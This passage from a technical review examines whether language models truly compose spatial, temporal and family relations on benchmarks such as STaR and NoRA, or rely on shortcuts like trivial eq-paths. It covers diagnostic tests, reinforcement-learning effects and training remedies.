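| 2 | tppi, po | po, tppi, ntppi | ec, ntpp | po, tpp, ntpp | po |
| 3 | tppi, dc | dc, ec, po, tppi, ntppi | ec, ntpp | po, tpp, ntpp | po |
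| 4 | tppi, dc | dc, ec, po, tppi, ntppi | ec, ntppi | dc | dc |

Problems 1 and 2 are the matched pair. Problem 2 replaces eq with tppi, which removes the only trivial path, but po is still the only relation that both paths allow. A model that applies the table solves both problems, while one that relies on trivial paths can only guess on problem 2.

A model could still get problem 2 right without composing any relations by copying a prominent label, since one link is still labelled po. Problem 3 guards against this because po no longer appears anywhere in the graph. Problem 4 detects models that answer po regardless of the graph.

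A model might also do worse after any unfamiliar change, so the test needs a control edit that keeps the trivial path intact. In problem 1, replacing ec with po is such an edit, because po followed by ntpp allows the same three relations as ec followed by ntpp. If accuracy falls as much after this edit as after the removal of eq, losing the trivial path does not explain the drop.

Similar pairs exist for every answer except eq, which always requires a chain of eq links. For ec, the paths (ec, eq) and (ec, tpp) become (ec, tppi) and (ec, tpp). For tppi, the paths (eq, tppi) and (tppi, tpp) become (tppi, tppi) and (tppi, tpp). Adding the same number of eq links to every path lengthens the pairs without changing the answers.

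Testing in pairs also takes fewer problems than comparing separate groups. Suppose a model solves exactly one problem in each of 20 pairs, and in 18 of the pairs it solves the one with the trivial path. If the edit made no difference, the model would favor the trivial path in 18 or more of the 20 pairs about once in 5,000 tries.

### Planting a signal

An experimenter can also plant a shortcut in the training data. The planted signal matches the correct answer throughout training but conflicts with it in the test problems. The shortcut rate is how often the model's test answers follow the signal, and it shows which rule produced the errors as well as how many there are.

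Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, did this with small transformers trained from scratch to evaluate expressions such as add(square(2), double(4)), which equals 2 because each result keeps only its last digit. A full-text model worked through each calculation in a single running text and could read all of it. A recursive model solved each sub-expression in a separate context and passed back only the result. The researchers placed each signal where the full-text model could read it but the recursive model could not when computing the final answer.

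In one construction, the expression was add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is itself a long expression with the value z. During training, the researchers set Y to z − z⁴ modulo 10, so the last digit of the sum, which was the answer, always equalled z. If z is 3, z⁴ is 81, which ends in 1, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. A model could get this answer by doing the final addition or by copying z from earlier in the text. At test time, the researchers drew a new value for Y. If z is still 3 and Y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying z gives 3.

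They built six such cases and tested each on 300 expressions with the signal intact and 300 with it broken:

| Planted signal | Full-text accuracy, signal intact | Full-text accuracy, signal broken | Full-text answers that follow the broken signal | Recursive accuracy, signal broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a deep sub-expression | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Number hidden in a helper calculation | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
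| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions where a zero is returned | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer is at an odd or even position | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

In the first five cases the answer is a digit, so a random guess would match the signal about 10% of the time. The observed rates are much higher, which is strong evidence that the full-text model had learned the planted rule. In the last case the answer is true or false and the broken signal is always wrong, so every error matches the signal and the shortcut rate adds no information beyond the accuracy. The accuracy of 9.7% is still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

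Yang and colleagues attribute the results to a bias towards rules with short descriptions, but they do not measure how long a description each rule needs inside the network. The explanation isn't obvious for the sums, where the intended last step adds two digits and the planted rule adds three from elsewhere in the text.

The recursive model's high scores show that the test expressions were solvable and that the training data was enough to learn the intended calculation. A badly designed signal can make the test meaningless, so the researchers discarded designs in which the recursive model's view did not determine the right answer, and others in which the model could work out the hidden value. Squaring twice prevents the model from working out the hidden value, since the fourth powers of 1, 3, 7 and 9 all end in 1.

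These were six-layer networks with roughly ten million parameters, and the signal was perfectly reliable in training. A fine-tuned language model might behave differently, especially if the signal sometimes failed.

This method can't target the trivial path directly, because an experimenter can remove that path but can't make it misleading. The method does suit looser cues. If Qwen2.5-14B answers ntppi whenever that label is prominent, researchers could collect problems where ntppi is prominent but wrong and count how often the model still gives it.

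### Renaming the relations

Consistently replacing the names in a problem does not change its logic. If accuracy falls with the new names, the model was relying partly on what it had learned about the old ones.

In their 2024 test of single compositions, Cohn and Blackwell described the RCC-8 relations in words, once with the usual names and once with invented ones such as "narkil" for ec. They scored each answer by its overlap with the correct set, dividing the number of relations in both sets by the number in at least one. All six models did worse with the invented names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.69 to 0.58, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.33 to 0.25, below the 0.31 expected from guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell only from 0.51 to 0.49.

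Inventing neutral names takes some care. "Fablon", the replacement for dc, turned out to be the name of a real sticky-backed material. For QSTRBench, Cohn and Blackwell generated seven-letter words from letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice* and rejected any that were too similar to an English word.

A harsher version of the test swaps the real names, so that EQ carries the description of EC and the reverse, with similar swaps for the other six. It is harsher because invented names only take away the help of familiar ones, while swapped names mislead a model that ignores the descriptions. Such a model's errors should follow the old meanings, much as they follow a broken signal.

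The same idea would work on the fine-tuned STaR models, which receive relations as number codes. An experimenter could swap the codes for eq and po everywhere in the prompt, including the key and the composition table. Before the swap, the path 128, 64 means eq, ntppi, which proves ntppi. Afterward it would mean po, ntppi, which leaves five relations possible. A model that had learned to skip 128 would still answer 64.

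Neither passing nor failing the renaming test would settle whether the model composes relations. A model that composes correctly would still fail if it had memorised the whole table in the old codes, and one that only ever uses trivial paths would pass if it read the key to find the code for equality. Renaming shows whether a model gets the relations from the key or from memory. The matched pairs are better suited to showing whether it composes them.

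### Problems that paths alone cannot solve

A benchmark can also make a class of shortcuts useless. Das and colleagues designed NoRA so that many answers depend on facts that lie off every path between the two people in question. In a paraphrase of one example, Ann is Kim's maternal aunt, and Kim's parent Lee has no sons. Kim must therefore be a daughter, so she is Ann's niece. Lee is not on the path between Kim and Ann, so a model that only combines relations along that path can't tell whether Kim is a niece or a nephew.

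NoRA has 284 rules about families, homes, schools and workplaces, and models have to learn them from examples. Some rules are constraints, such as the rule that an underage person cannot be a parent. Das and colleagues limited the difficulty of the training problems on four measures and built a test set that goes beyond each limit. The last column gives the scores of an edge transformer, a transformer variant designed for relational reasoning:

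| Measure | What it counts | Training limit | Accuracy beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | rule applications in the shortest derivation | 6 | 0.741 |
| Reasoning width | distinct derivations needed to cover every reading of the ambiguous facts | 5 | 0.703 |
| Backtrack load | rule applications divided by the number of entities involved | 1.5 | 0.245 |
| Off-path edge count | links in the derivation that are on no path between the queried entities | 2 | 0.060 |

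The same model scored 0.885 on new problems within the training limits. A version that could represent several relations between the same two people scored much higher on backtrack load, at 0.785, but only 0.037 on the off-path problems. The training problems included up to two off-path links, so these models had been trained on problems of this general kind.

The scoring makes the off-path result look somewhat worse than it is. Several relations can hold at once, and a model gets credit only if it predicts all of them, so predicting "aunt" but not "maternal aunt" scores zero. Under a weighted F1, which gives partial credit, the edge transformer's off-path score rises from 0.060 to 0.413.

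The graph network that Khalid and Schockaert built for STaR solves nearly every STaR problem, but its best version got less than 1% of NoRA's off-path problems fully right. Its design is based on the assumption that combining paths is enough, which is true of STaR. Performance also depends on the rules. Das and colleagues made a second dataset, about drugs, genes and diseases, with only 55 rules. On its off-path problems, one version of the graph network scored 0.772, compared with 0.495 for the edge transformer.

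### Difficulty and the easiest derivation

The good scores on reasoning width surprised Das and colleagues, who had expected ambiguity to be hard. For example, a story might include the fact that Rob is a colleague of either Sean or Shah. Shah is underage, and underage people cannot be colleagues, so it must be Sean. A question about where Rob lives requires this step, because colleagues live in the same place and the story gives Sean's home. The step isn't needed to answer whether Rob is Daisy's brother, because the story already establishes that he is her male sibling. Both questions have a reasoning width of 2, because the measure counts the proof that rules out Shah even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

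The researchers then separated the 390 test problems that truly required a model to rule out one reading of an ambiguous fact from the other 6,062. The edge transformer solved 51% of the 390 and 81% of the rest. Failing all 390 would have lowered its overall score only from about 79% to 76%.

Depth had a similar problem. Randomly generated stories that need many steps tend to need few off-path links, so deep problems can be easy in other respects. When the researchers compared problems with similar backtrack load and width, the more flexible edge transformer's score fell from above 0.8 at depth 4 to between about 0.2 and 0.6 at depth 6.

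The reasoning model o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, was also tested on problems without ambiguity. Given all the rules and two worked examples, it solved nearly all the problems with no off-path links, but none of the depth-7 problems with three. Strangely, it did slightly better on deeper problems of this kind.

The reason was that o3 had already learned that a sibling's sibling is also a sibling, which NoRA's rules do not state directly. Deriving this fact from the rules takes at least four steps through the parents, but o3 could apply it in one. Every problem that o3 solved at a depth above 9 contained this inference. The fact follows from NoRA's rules and never leads to a wrong answer there, so it resembles a useful lemma more than a shortcut that fails elsewhere. But it made those problems much easier for o3 than their depth suggested.

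Das and colleagues also prompted o3 to list the rules behind each answer, since a right answer with the wrong rules could point to a shortcut. The listed rules were often relevant, but many were missing, especially when the problem had off-path links. These lists are weaker evidence than a subset split, because a model's account of its own method may be inaccurate.

Both cases arise because the measures count steps in the derivation the designers had in mind, while a model can use an easier one. Path length in STaR has the same flaw because it counts eq links. A better measure would count the steps in the easiest derivation available to the model. Nobody can list everything a language model has learned, but researchers can at least allow for the shortcuts they have found. For STaR, they could drop the eq links before counting a path's length and report problems with trivial paths separately.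 In a revised version of NoRA, Das and colleagues adjusted the rules to deal with the sibling inference, and models still did poorly on off-path problems.

### Looking inside the network

Unlike these tests, which infer a model's method from its answers, activation patching intervenes in the model's calculation. As *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes it, researchers run a model on a problem it solves and on an altered version it gets wrong. They then copy one internal activation, the numbers that some part of the network produces, from the successful run into the failed one. If the model then answers correctly, that activation carries information the model needs. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) uses the method to trace how language models do multi-step arithmetic without writing down the steps.

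The small RCC-8 problems above would suit a variant of this experiment. The path ec, ntppi makes the answer dc in problem 4, and the path ec, ntpp makes it po in problem 3. A researcher could run a model on problem 4 and copy in activations from problem 3, one layer and one position at a time. Copying at the links' positions in the earliest layer would just recreate problem 3. But if copying at a single position in a later layer changed the answer to po, that position would have to hold a summary of the path. The model could not have copied po from a link, because neither graph contains that label, and a model that only looks for trivial paths would not need such a summary.

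The experiment requires a model that solves both problems and whose activations researchers can read. The models that Khalid and colleagues fine-tuned are openly available, so the main obstacle may be finding one that solves enough problems that have no trivial path.

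## Whether written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning remove the shortcut

The fine-tuned STaR models had to answer without writing anything down first. A reasoning model can write down each composition as an intermediate step and read it back later. This makes the composition table easier to use, but how much it helps depends on how many paths a problem has.

### One running result or several stored sets

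On a single path, each step needs only the latest result, the next label and the table. For the path tpp, tpp, ntpp, a model can write {tpp, ntpp} after the second link and {ntpp} after the third.

With several paths, the model has to find every path, keep the final set for each one while it works on the next, and then intersect the sets.

The number of steps also depends on the order of work. The 31-link graph from the STaR study has 150 routes of nine links each, so composing them one at a time takes 1,200 compositions. The model needs only 19 compositions and 11 intersections if it composes the two-link paths within each bundle, intersects their results, and then joins the bundles. But to do this, it must identify where routes meet and store a set of relations there, as the algebraic closure algorithm does.

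### STaR scores from early 2025

Khalid and colleagues tested three reasoning models without training them on STaR. One was o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025. The other two were "distilled" versions of Qwen2.5, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked solutions from its larger reasoning model R1. Each score comes from 50 problems:

| Paths | Links per path | o3-mini, regions | o3-mini, time | Distilled 7B, regions | Distilled 14B, regions |
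|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 78% | 8% | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 68% | 56% | 12% | 24% |
| 2 | 9 | 48% | 44% | 6% | 26% |
| 3 | 8 | 56% | 34% | 12% | 14% |
| 3 | 9 | 30% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 8 | 44% | 36% | 10% | 16% |

o3-mini's accuracy on RCC-8 problems with nine links per path fell from 90% with one path to 48% with two and 30% with three. The fine-tuned models' accuracy was about the same with two, three and four paths.

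Mistakes in composition alone would not produce such a steep fall. If o3-mini got a whole path right 90% of the time and needed every path to be right, it would score 81% with two paths and 73% with three. A drop in the number of trivial paths would not explain the fall either, because by the cautious count used earlier, the share of problems with a trivial path falls only from 62.5% for one-path problems to 50% for three-path problems.

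Khalid and colleagues found that o3-mini's accuracy fell roughly linearly as the number of required intersections rose. They counted intersections by subtracting one from the number of links arriving at each node and adding up the results. This fits the idea that combining sets is the difficult part, although larger graphs also have more routes to find.

The distilled models' results are weaker evidence about the effect of several paths, because these models did badly even with one. The paper describes them as below chance whenever there were two or more paths, but its table shows the 14B model scoring 24% and 26% on two-path RCC-8 problems, about twice the chance level. The 14B model also did very badly on QSTRBench, which tests single compositions. Cohn and Blackwell counted 7,844 relations in the correct answers to the composition questions. The 14B model named only 189 of them, while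 the full R1 model named 5,160.

### Missed routes and a faulty table entry

The distilled models tried to list whole routes from source to target, but Khalid and colleagues found that the share they listed fell roughly exponentially as the number of routes grew. The 7B model also wrote less when there were more routes. The researchers suggest that it was giving up early, though the length of its output can't show why it stopped.

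The paper prints one distilled model's full reasoning about the 31-link graph, which contains several errors. The list of links at the start contradicts itself, because it gives one path between nodes 10 and 16 as tpp, eq and another as eq, dc, which would make the relation both tpp and dc. STaR graphs are meant to be consistent, so the model probably copied some labels incorrectly. It then failed to find table entries that were in the prompt, such as the one for eq followed by eq.

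The model finally answered eq, partly because many of the links were labelled eq. That answer was impossible given the model's own list. Every route crosses the link from node 16 to node 17, which the model had listed as dc, so no chain of eq links could connect the source to the target.

The reasoning also shows the effect of one of the errors in the prompt, the empty table entry for dc followed by dc. The model took the empty entry literally and concluded that only five relations were possible at a step where all eight were.

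This error could have contributed to o3-mini's drop in performance from one-path to two-path problems. One-path problems never need the faulty entry, because once all eight relations are possible, no later link can narrow them down. With more paths, one can contain two dc links in a row and provide no information. A model that followed the table would then conclude that no relation was possible. o3-mini may have already learned the correct entry, but nobody has rerun the test with a corrected table. The interval problems show a similar drop, but their prompt may have had the same fault, since the paper's printed table leaves the corresponding cells blank.

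### How much of the 90% could come from trivial paths

The 90% score on one-path RCC-8 problems is less impressive than it looks, because with balanced answers and no subgraphs, a model that used trivial paths and otherwise guessed would average at least 75%.

If o3-mini's true accuracy were 75%, it would get 45 or more of 50 problems right only about 0.7% of the time, so its accuracy is probably higher. If it solved every problem with a trivial path, and these made up five eighths of the sample, it must also have solved about 73% of the others. It could have done so by using the composition table or just by checking which labels occur.

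The 78% on one-path interval problems is better evidence of composition. "Equals" is the only interval relation that always requires a trivial path when there is just one path. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 97 of the 169 interval compositions give a single relation. Only 25 of those (26%) involve "equals", compared with 15 of 27 (56%) in RCC-8. A model that only skipped "equals" links would therefore do much worse on interval problems than on RCC-8 problems, although some interval answers still have obvious label cues.

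### Did o3-mini use the trivial path rule?

Khalid and colleagues seem to give two different answers. They say that o3-mini did not use the insight that eq can be the answer only if there is a chain of eq links. They also say that all the reasoning models used trivial paths, citing higher accuracy on problems with such a path.

Both statements can be true because they are about different inferences. A single chain of eq links is enough to show that the answer is eq. Ruling eq out requires establishing that no such chain exists anywhere in the graph and that nothing else can prove eq. A model that checks only some of the routes can do the first but not the second, and it will also miss many of the chains that do exist. If only one of 150 routes is trivial, a model that checks ten at random has about a 7% chance of finding it.

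This account fits o3-mini's results by relation, where it solved only three of the six eq problems and once answered eq wrongly.

The higher accuracy on problems with trivial paths is weaker evidence for a shortcut than the paper suggests, because those problems are also easier for a model that uses the table. In Cohn and Blackwell's RCC-8 tests, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort used an average of 132 reasoning tokens on questions involving eq and 1,267 on questions involving tppi.

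### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published STaR scores for newer reasoning models, so o3-mini's results should not be taken as the current limit. Newer models do far better on single compositions. In QSTRBench, GPT-5 answered 74, 75 and 77 of the 80 RCC-8 questions correctly in three runs. No model got all 80 right. Only one of GPT-5's 14 errors across the three runs was about composition, and the other 13 were about which relations can directly follow one another as regions move or change shape.

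Writing out the reasoning seems to help even on these short questions. GPT-5.1 averaged only 24 tokens per question and scored 22% on the whole benchmark. Its predecessor, GPT-5, averaged 4,149 tokens and scored 90%, and its successor, GPT-5.2, averaged 1,845 and scored 89%. The models differ in other ways too, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large drop between strong models.

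Reasoning models can also follow a prompt that conflicts with what they have memorised. In Cohn and Blackwell's test with swapped RCC-8 names, OpenAI's o1 still scored 80%. Its score fell to 53% when the prompt used invented names and simple text diagrams instead of descriptions.

A single composition is easier than a STaR problem because it involves no path search, growing sets or intersections. QSTRBench is harder in one respect, since models have to work out each composition without a table. Even a small error rate compounds over many compositions. At its rate of one mistake in 192 RCC-8 compositions, GPT-5 would get 16 in a row right about 92% of the time. If each of those 16 steps involved three possible relations, it would need to get 48 compositions right, and the chance would fall to 78%.

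Zhou and colleagues tested reasoning models, without external solvers, on networks of interval relations, where information from several paths can matter. They checked the written steps as well as the answers. Mid-sized models reached the right answer through invalid steps about 28% of the time. The more advanced models mainly failed by producing valid reasoning that grew too long to finish.

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) compares how Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 perform on tasks that require keeping one running result and tasks that require considering many items at once. In one chemistry task, the models had to decide whether all the molecules in a list had the same formula, which they could do by comparing each molecule with a single formula. Average accuracy rose from 56% with five molecules to 71% with 50. In another task, they had to find the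 molecules missing from a family, which required keeping track of the ones already listed. The share they found fell from 30% to 21% as the family grew from five molecules to 50.

The second task also requires inventing molecular structures, so memory may not be the only difficulty. Raising the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens added only two or three percentage points on two number-pattern tasks and almost nothing in chemistry. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

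### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

In the reinforcement learning discussed here, the model writes several attempts at each problem without being given answers to copy. A program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on tasks with data structures, such as lists and search trees, in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. In one task, the model must start with the list [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Positions are counted from zero, so the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30. For these tasks, length means both the initial size of the structure and the number of operations.

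The supervised version learned from worked solutions that a program filled in step by step. The reinforcement learning version got a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The supervised version did well on problems of the same lengths as those in training but much worse on longer ones, while the reinforcement learning version's performance dropped less. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the values.

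The supervised model here had seen complete solutions, so a lack of written steps can't explain its failure, though it might explain the failure on STaR. The model may have failed because it only practised continuing from correct text, while reinforcement learning let the model practise on its own attempts. The two runs also differed in learning rate and amount of data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

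He and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on single operations alone, which often improved those operations but did not reliably help with sequences of them. Training on sequences improved sequences and mostly preserved or improved single operations. The gap was largest in a task where the model had to split a list, summarise each part and merge the summaries. Every version of the model was almost perfect on the separate steps, but as the lists grew, the version trained only on those steps soon fell to nearly zero on the full task. The version trained on the full task did much better, though it also declined sharply with length. Merging summaries resembles intersecting the sets from several paths.

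Their theoretical explanation is a bound on the chance of failing a long task:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps, and C measures how poorly the single-step training covers the situations that arise in the long task. C is at least the number of steps, T, if the model can reach every step without an error. With perfect coverage, a 1% error rate and 16 steps, the chance of failure is at most 16%. If some situations never occur in the single-step training, as can happen when branches merge, the bound does not apply, and a model could make no single-step errors in training but still fail the whole task.

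Training on sequences also helped when the researchers changed the shape of the problems. The trained model beat the original on every version of the search trees and graphs they tried, though by less on lopsided trees and sparse graphs. It improved only modestly on tasks that needed new skills, such as building trees from two-dimensional points or extracting a problem from a story about clinic appointments. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning covers only length, so it does not show which method works better under the other changes.

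These tasks also leave less room for shortcuts than STaR does, because a model is very unlikely to guess a whole list of numbers correctly. A random guess on one of STaR's RCC-8 problems is right one time in eight.

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on multiple-choice logic problems, where guessing can also be rewarded. To limit shortcuts, their problem generator gives every option a proof of the same depth, then breaks the proof of each incorrect option by removing or altering a randomly chosen fact or rule that it needs. Some versions include disjunctive rules, such as "if Alice is a pet, then Alice is a cat or a dog".

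The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the proof depth D:

T ∝ D^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 for simple if-then rules and 2.60 for the richest logic, which included disjunction. Doubling the depth took about twice as many steps for the simple rules and about six times as many for the richest logic. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach models to handle rules that leave several possibilities open, but the number of steps needed rises quickly with depth.

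### How rewarding the final answer can favour a shortcut

A reward for the final answer does not depend on how the model found it. He and colleagues trained with a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. In its standard form, each attempt gets a score of

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely.

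Suppose a model makes five attempts at a STaR problem that has a trivial path. Three attempts use that path and get the right answer. The other two compose every path, and one of them gets the wrong answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each correct attempt scores +0.5 and the wrong one scores −2. The scores total +1.5 for the shortcut and −1.5 for full composition, so training on this problem favours the shortcut even though one of the full compositions was correct. Once all five attempts are right, the rewards no longer differ, so the model learns nothing more from the problem.

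Training on problems without a trivial path can instead reinforce composition, if the model gets more of them right by composing than by guessing. If composing gives the right answer only 10% of the time and guessing does better, training reinforces guessing. The result depends on how many problems have no trivial path and how well the model can already compose.

A model gets the most reward by taking a trivial path when there is one and using the table otherwise. But training may only teach it to take trivial paths, because its use of the table is so unreliable at the start.

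Other tasks show the same weakness in the reward. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that mistook repulsion for attraction in a physics question about pairs of magnets but still chose the right option. Training that checks only the answer would have rewarded this reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that such rewards may encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, because guessing yields more reward than giving up. It presents this as a conjecture that still needs to be tested in a controlled training experiment.

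Rewarding only the answer can also produce real step-by-step reasoning. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves this for a task in which a transformer must follow a chain of links to its end. The task cannot be solved in one step, and the result holds only with suitable training data.

Reinforcement learning may mostly strengthen methods that a model already sometimes uses. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counted an improvement as new knowledge only if the original model had finished eight attempts at a problem and got them all wrong. By that standard, training mostly made models more consistent and more likely to finish in time, and rarely let them solve new problems. On STaR, a model that already notices some trivial paths might learn to find them more reliably without getting better at combining sets. Nobody seems to have tested this by training a model on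 STaR with reinforcement learning.

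## Ways to make models learn the rule

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both strengthen a shortcut as long as it solves enough of the training problems. Researchers can respond by changing the problems, how much each one counts in training, or the network's design, or by giving part of the work to another program.

### Changing the STaR generator

The simplest change is to discard most of the problems that have a trivial path, which a short search program can detect. Based on the earlier count of the smallest two-path problems, this would remove about two thirds of the generated problems, so the generator would have to produce about three times as many. The extra generation would take little compute compared with training.

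It is better to keep all the eq problems and cap the share with trivial paths at, say, 10% for each of the other answers than to discard every problem with a trivial path. The answer eq always requires a chain of eq links, so discarding them all would remove every eq problem, and a model would never learn to give that answer. With the cap, eq links might become rare outside eq problems, which would create a new cue. The generator can prevent this by padding the other problems, for example by turning tppi, tppi into eq, tppi, eq, tppi, which is not a trivial path.

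It is harder to keep the problems varied. The composition table shows how many different pairs of two-link paths settle each answer without a trivial path:

| Correct answer | Pairs without a trivial path |
|---|---|
| dc | 159 |
| po | 88 |
| ntpp or ntppi | 60 each |
| ec | 4 |
| tpp or tppi | 3 each |
| eq | 0 |

If the generator gave every answer equal weight, it would repeat the same ten pairs for ec, tpp and tppi, and a model could memorise them. Starting from longer paths or from three paths gives more variety.

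Even when the answers are balanced, some table entries can appear more often than others. The generator could record which entries each problem uses and select problems so that every entry is used about equally often. It should also vary each entry's position and neighbours, since poor coverage of these hurt generalization in experiments by Pruthi and colleagues.

Training data can also include problems on which the shortcut and the rule disagree. This works against looser cues but, as with planted signals, not against the trivial path itself. Training can still penalise the default label a model gives when it finds no trivial path. If the seven answers other than eq are equally common among problems without a trivial path, any default label is right only one time in seven.

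Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a model on a revised STaR set, so the size of the effect is unknown. Experiments on other tasks suggest that such revisions mainly fix the errors they target. Abouzahra's enriched scenarios nearly eliminated the wrong withdrawals but did not teach the models to handle forbidden combinations. Balancing the number of rules in SimpleLogic left other cues in place.

### The shortcut that would remain

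For RCC-8, we can work out what a model could still exploit. Like the argument about padding, this one comes from the composition table and not from the STaR papers. The following rule looks only at the labels along each route from source to target, ignoring eq links:

1. If a route has no links left, answer eq.
2. If a route has only tppi and ntppi links, answer ntppi if any such route includes an ntppi link, and tppi otherwise.
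3. If a route has only tpp and ntpp links, answer ntpp if any such route includes an ntpp link, and tpp otherwise.
4. If a route has any number of tpp or ntpp links, then one dc or ec link, then any number of tppi or ntppi links, answer dc if any such route includes a dc, ntpp or ntppi link, and ec otherwise.
5. If no route has one of these forms, answer po.

The rule works because a path excludes po exactly when it has one of the first four forms. If the answer is not po, some path must exclude po, and that path leaves at most two candidates, such as tppi and ntppi. Only another path of the same form can exclude tppi and leave ntppi, so if there is none, the answer is tppi. The generator's expansions preserve these forms, even when they insert a subgraph.

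This rule solves every RCC-8 problem that the STaR generator can produce, without keeping sets of possible relations or intersecting them. It solves the earlier problem with the paths (tppi, tppi) and (tppi, tpp), which has no trivial path. Removing trivial paths would make the benchmark harder, but a high score would still not prove that a model combines sets.

The shortcut rule depends on STaR's guarantee that exactly one relation remains. The single path ec, ntpp allows po, tpp and ntpp, but the rule would answer only po. Asking for all possible relations would therefore defeat it. The generator already computes these sets, so the new labels would need almost no extra computation, and training could give equal coverage to all 49 composition-table entries that don't involve eq. However, scores would no longer be comparable with published ones.

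Asking for sets of relations would also make guessing harder. For QSTRBench, which does this, Cohn and Blackwell estimate the chance of a lucky guess as 1/(2ⁿ − 1) for n relations, or 1 in 255 for RCC-8. A model that had learned which sets are common could do better, since always answering "dc, ec, po, tpp or ntpp" would be right for 8 of the 49 entries.

Success after any of these changes would be evidence about the language model itself, because it would still do all the reasoning.

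### Weighting examples by their gradients

Another approach keeps the data but reduces the influence of examples that seem to teach a shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training, which compares each example with a small validation set on which the shortcut does not work.

The gradient of an example is the direction in which that example would push the model's weights. Let g be the gradient of one training example and v the average gradient of the validation set. The method computes two quantities:

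- A = cos(g, v), which is 1 if both push the weights in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
- R, the share of the example's gradient size that comes from the words of the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning steps before it.

With the settings used in the main experiments, each example gets a shortcut score S and a weight w:

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

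w = exp(−3S)

An example with A = 0.4 and R = 0.4 keeps its full weight of 1. An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.8 has S = 0.7, and its weight falls to 0.12.

The method also changes the direction of some gradients, a step the paper calls gradient surgery. When R is above 0.5, it halves the part of the gradient that comes from the answer. When A is below 0.3, it removes the part of g that lies along v. Removing that part makes sense when A is negative, because it would make the model worse on the validation set, but when A is between 0 and 0.3, the formula removes a part that would help.

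Cao and colleagues tested the method on three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether a is at least 5. In each task, 70% of the 2,000 training examples followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule. Averaged over the tasks:

| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
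| Removing examples the model quickly became confident about | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| New weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Full method | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The gain is large, but in its search over 80 combinations of settings, the paper also reports scores of 87.6% and 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings. The network had only 3.2 million parameters, and training took about 2.5 times as long as usual. Computing a separate gradient for every example would be more demanding for a model with billions of parameters.

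The shortcut in these tasks also differs from a trivial path, which never produces a wrong label. If a and b are random digits, the two rules disagree on 25 of the 100 possible pairs, so about one training label in six would be wrong by the true rule. The method may work partly by discounting these wrong labels, whereas a trivial path's examples might not conflict with the validation set at all.

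Another difficulty is that the fine-tuned models write only a number in their STaR answers, so R is 1 for every example. That would cut every weight by the same factor, so the weights would differ only because of A.

Finally, the method needs validation examples that are free of the shortcut. Cao and colleagues used 500, a quarter as many as they had for training, and did not report what happens if a model trains on them as well. The validation set can only steer a model away from shortcuts that its designers have found. For STaR, a program could easily generate problems without trivial paths, but the longer rule above would solve those too.

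### Building composition into a network

Khalid and Schockaert designed the epistemic graph neural network for STaR with the steps of the intended method built in. The network learns the composition table from examples, but it does not have to learn that relations compose or that information from different paths should be intersected.

For every entity, the network stores a list of probabilities over its possible relations to the source. At the start, the source has probability 1 for the identity relation, and every other entity has equal probabilities for all relations. Information then spreads along the links. If f holds the probabilities for one entity and r describes the link from it to the next, the message is

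message = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ rⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is a learned list of probabilities for the result of relation i followed by relation j. It corresponds to one entry in the composition table, and the sum corresponds to the union.

When several messages reach the same entity, the network takes the smallest value for each relation and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example, one path leaves po, tpp and ntpp, each with probability 1/3, and the other leaves dc, ec, po, tppi and ntppi, each with probability 1/5. Only po is above zero in both lists, so it has probability 1 after rescaling. Averaging the two lists would leave all seven relations possible.

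A second pass works backwards from the target, and the network combines the two passes at entities along one shortest path. It also runs several small copies of itself in parallel and adds their scores. The published formula gives about 2,300 parameters for the RCC-8 settings, compared with 7 billion in the smallest language model that Khalid and colleagues fine-tuned.

Khalid and Schockaert removed the main parts one at a time:

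| Version | RCC-8, average | RCC-8, three paths of nine links |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.96 | 0.80 |
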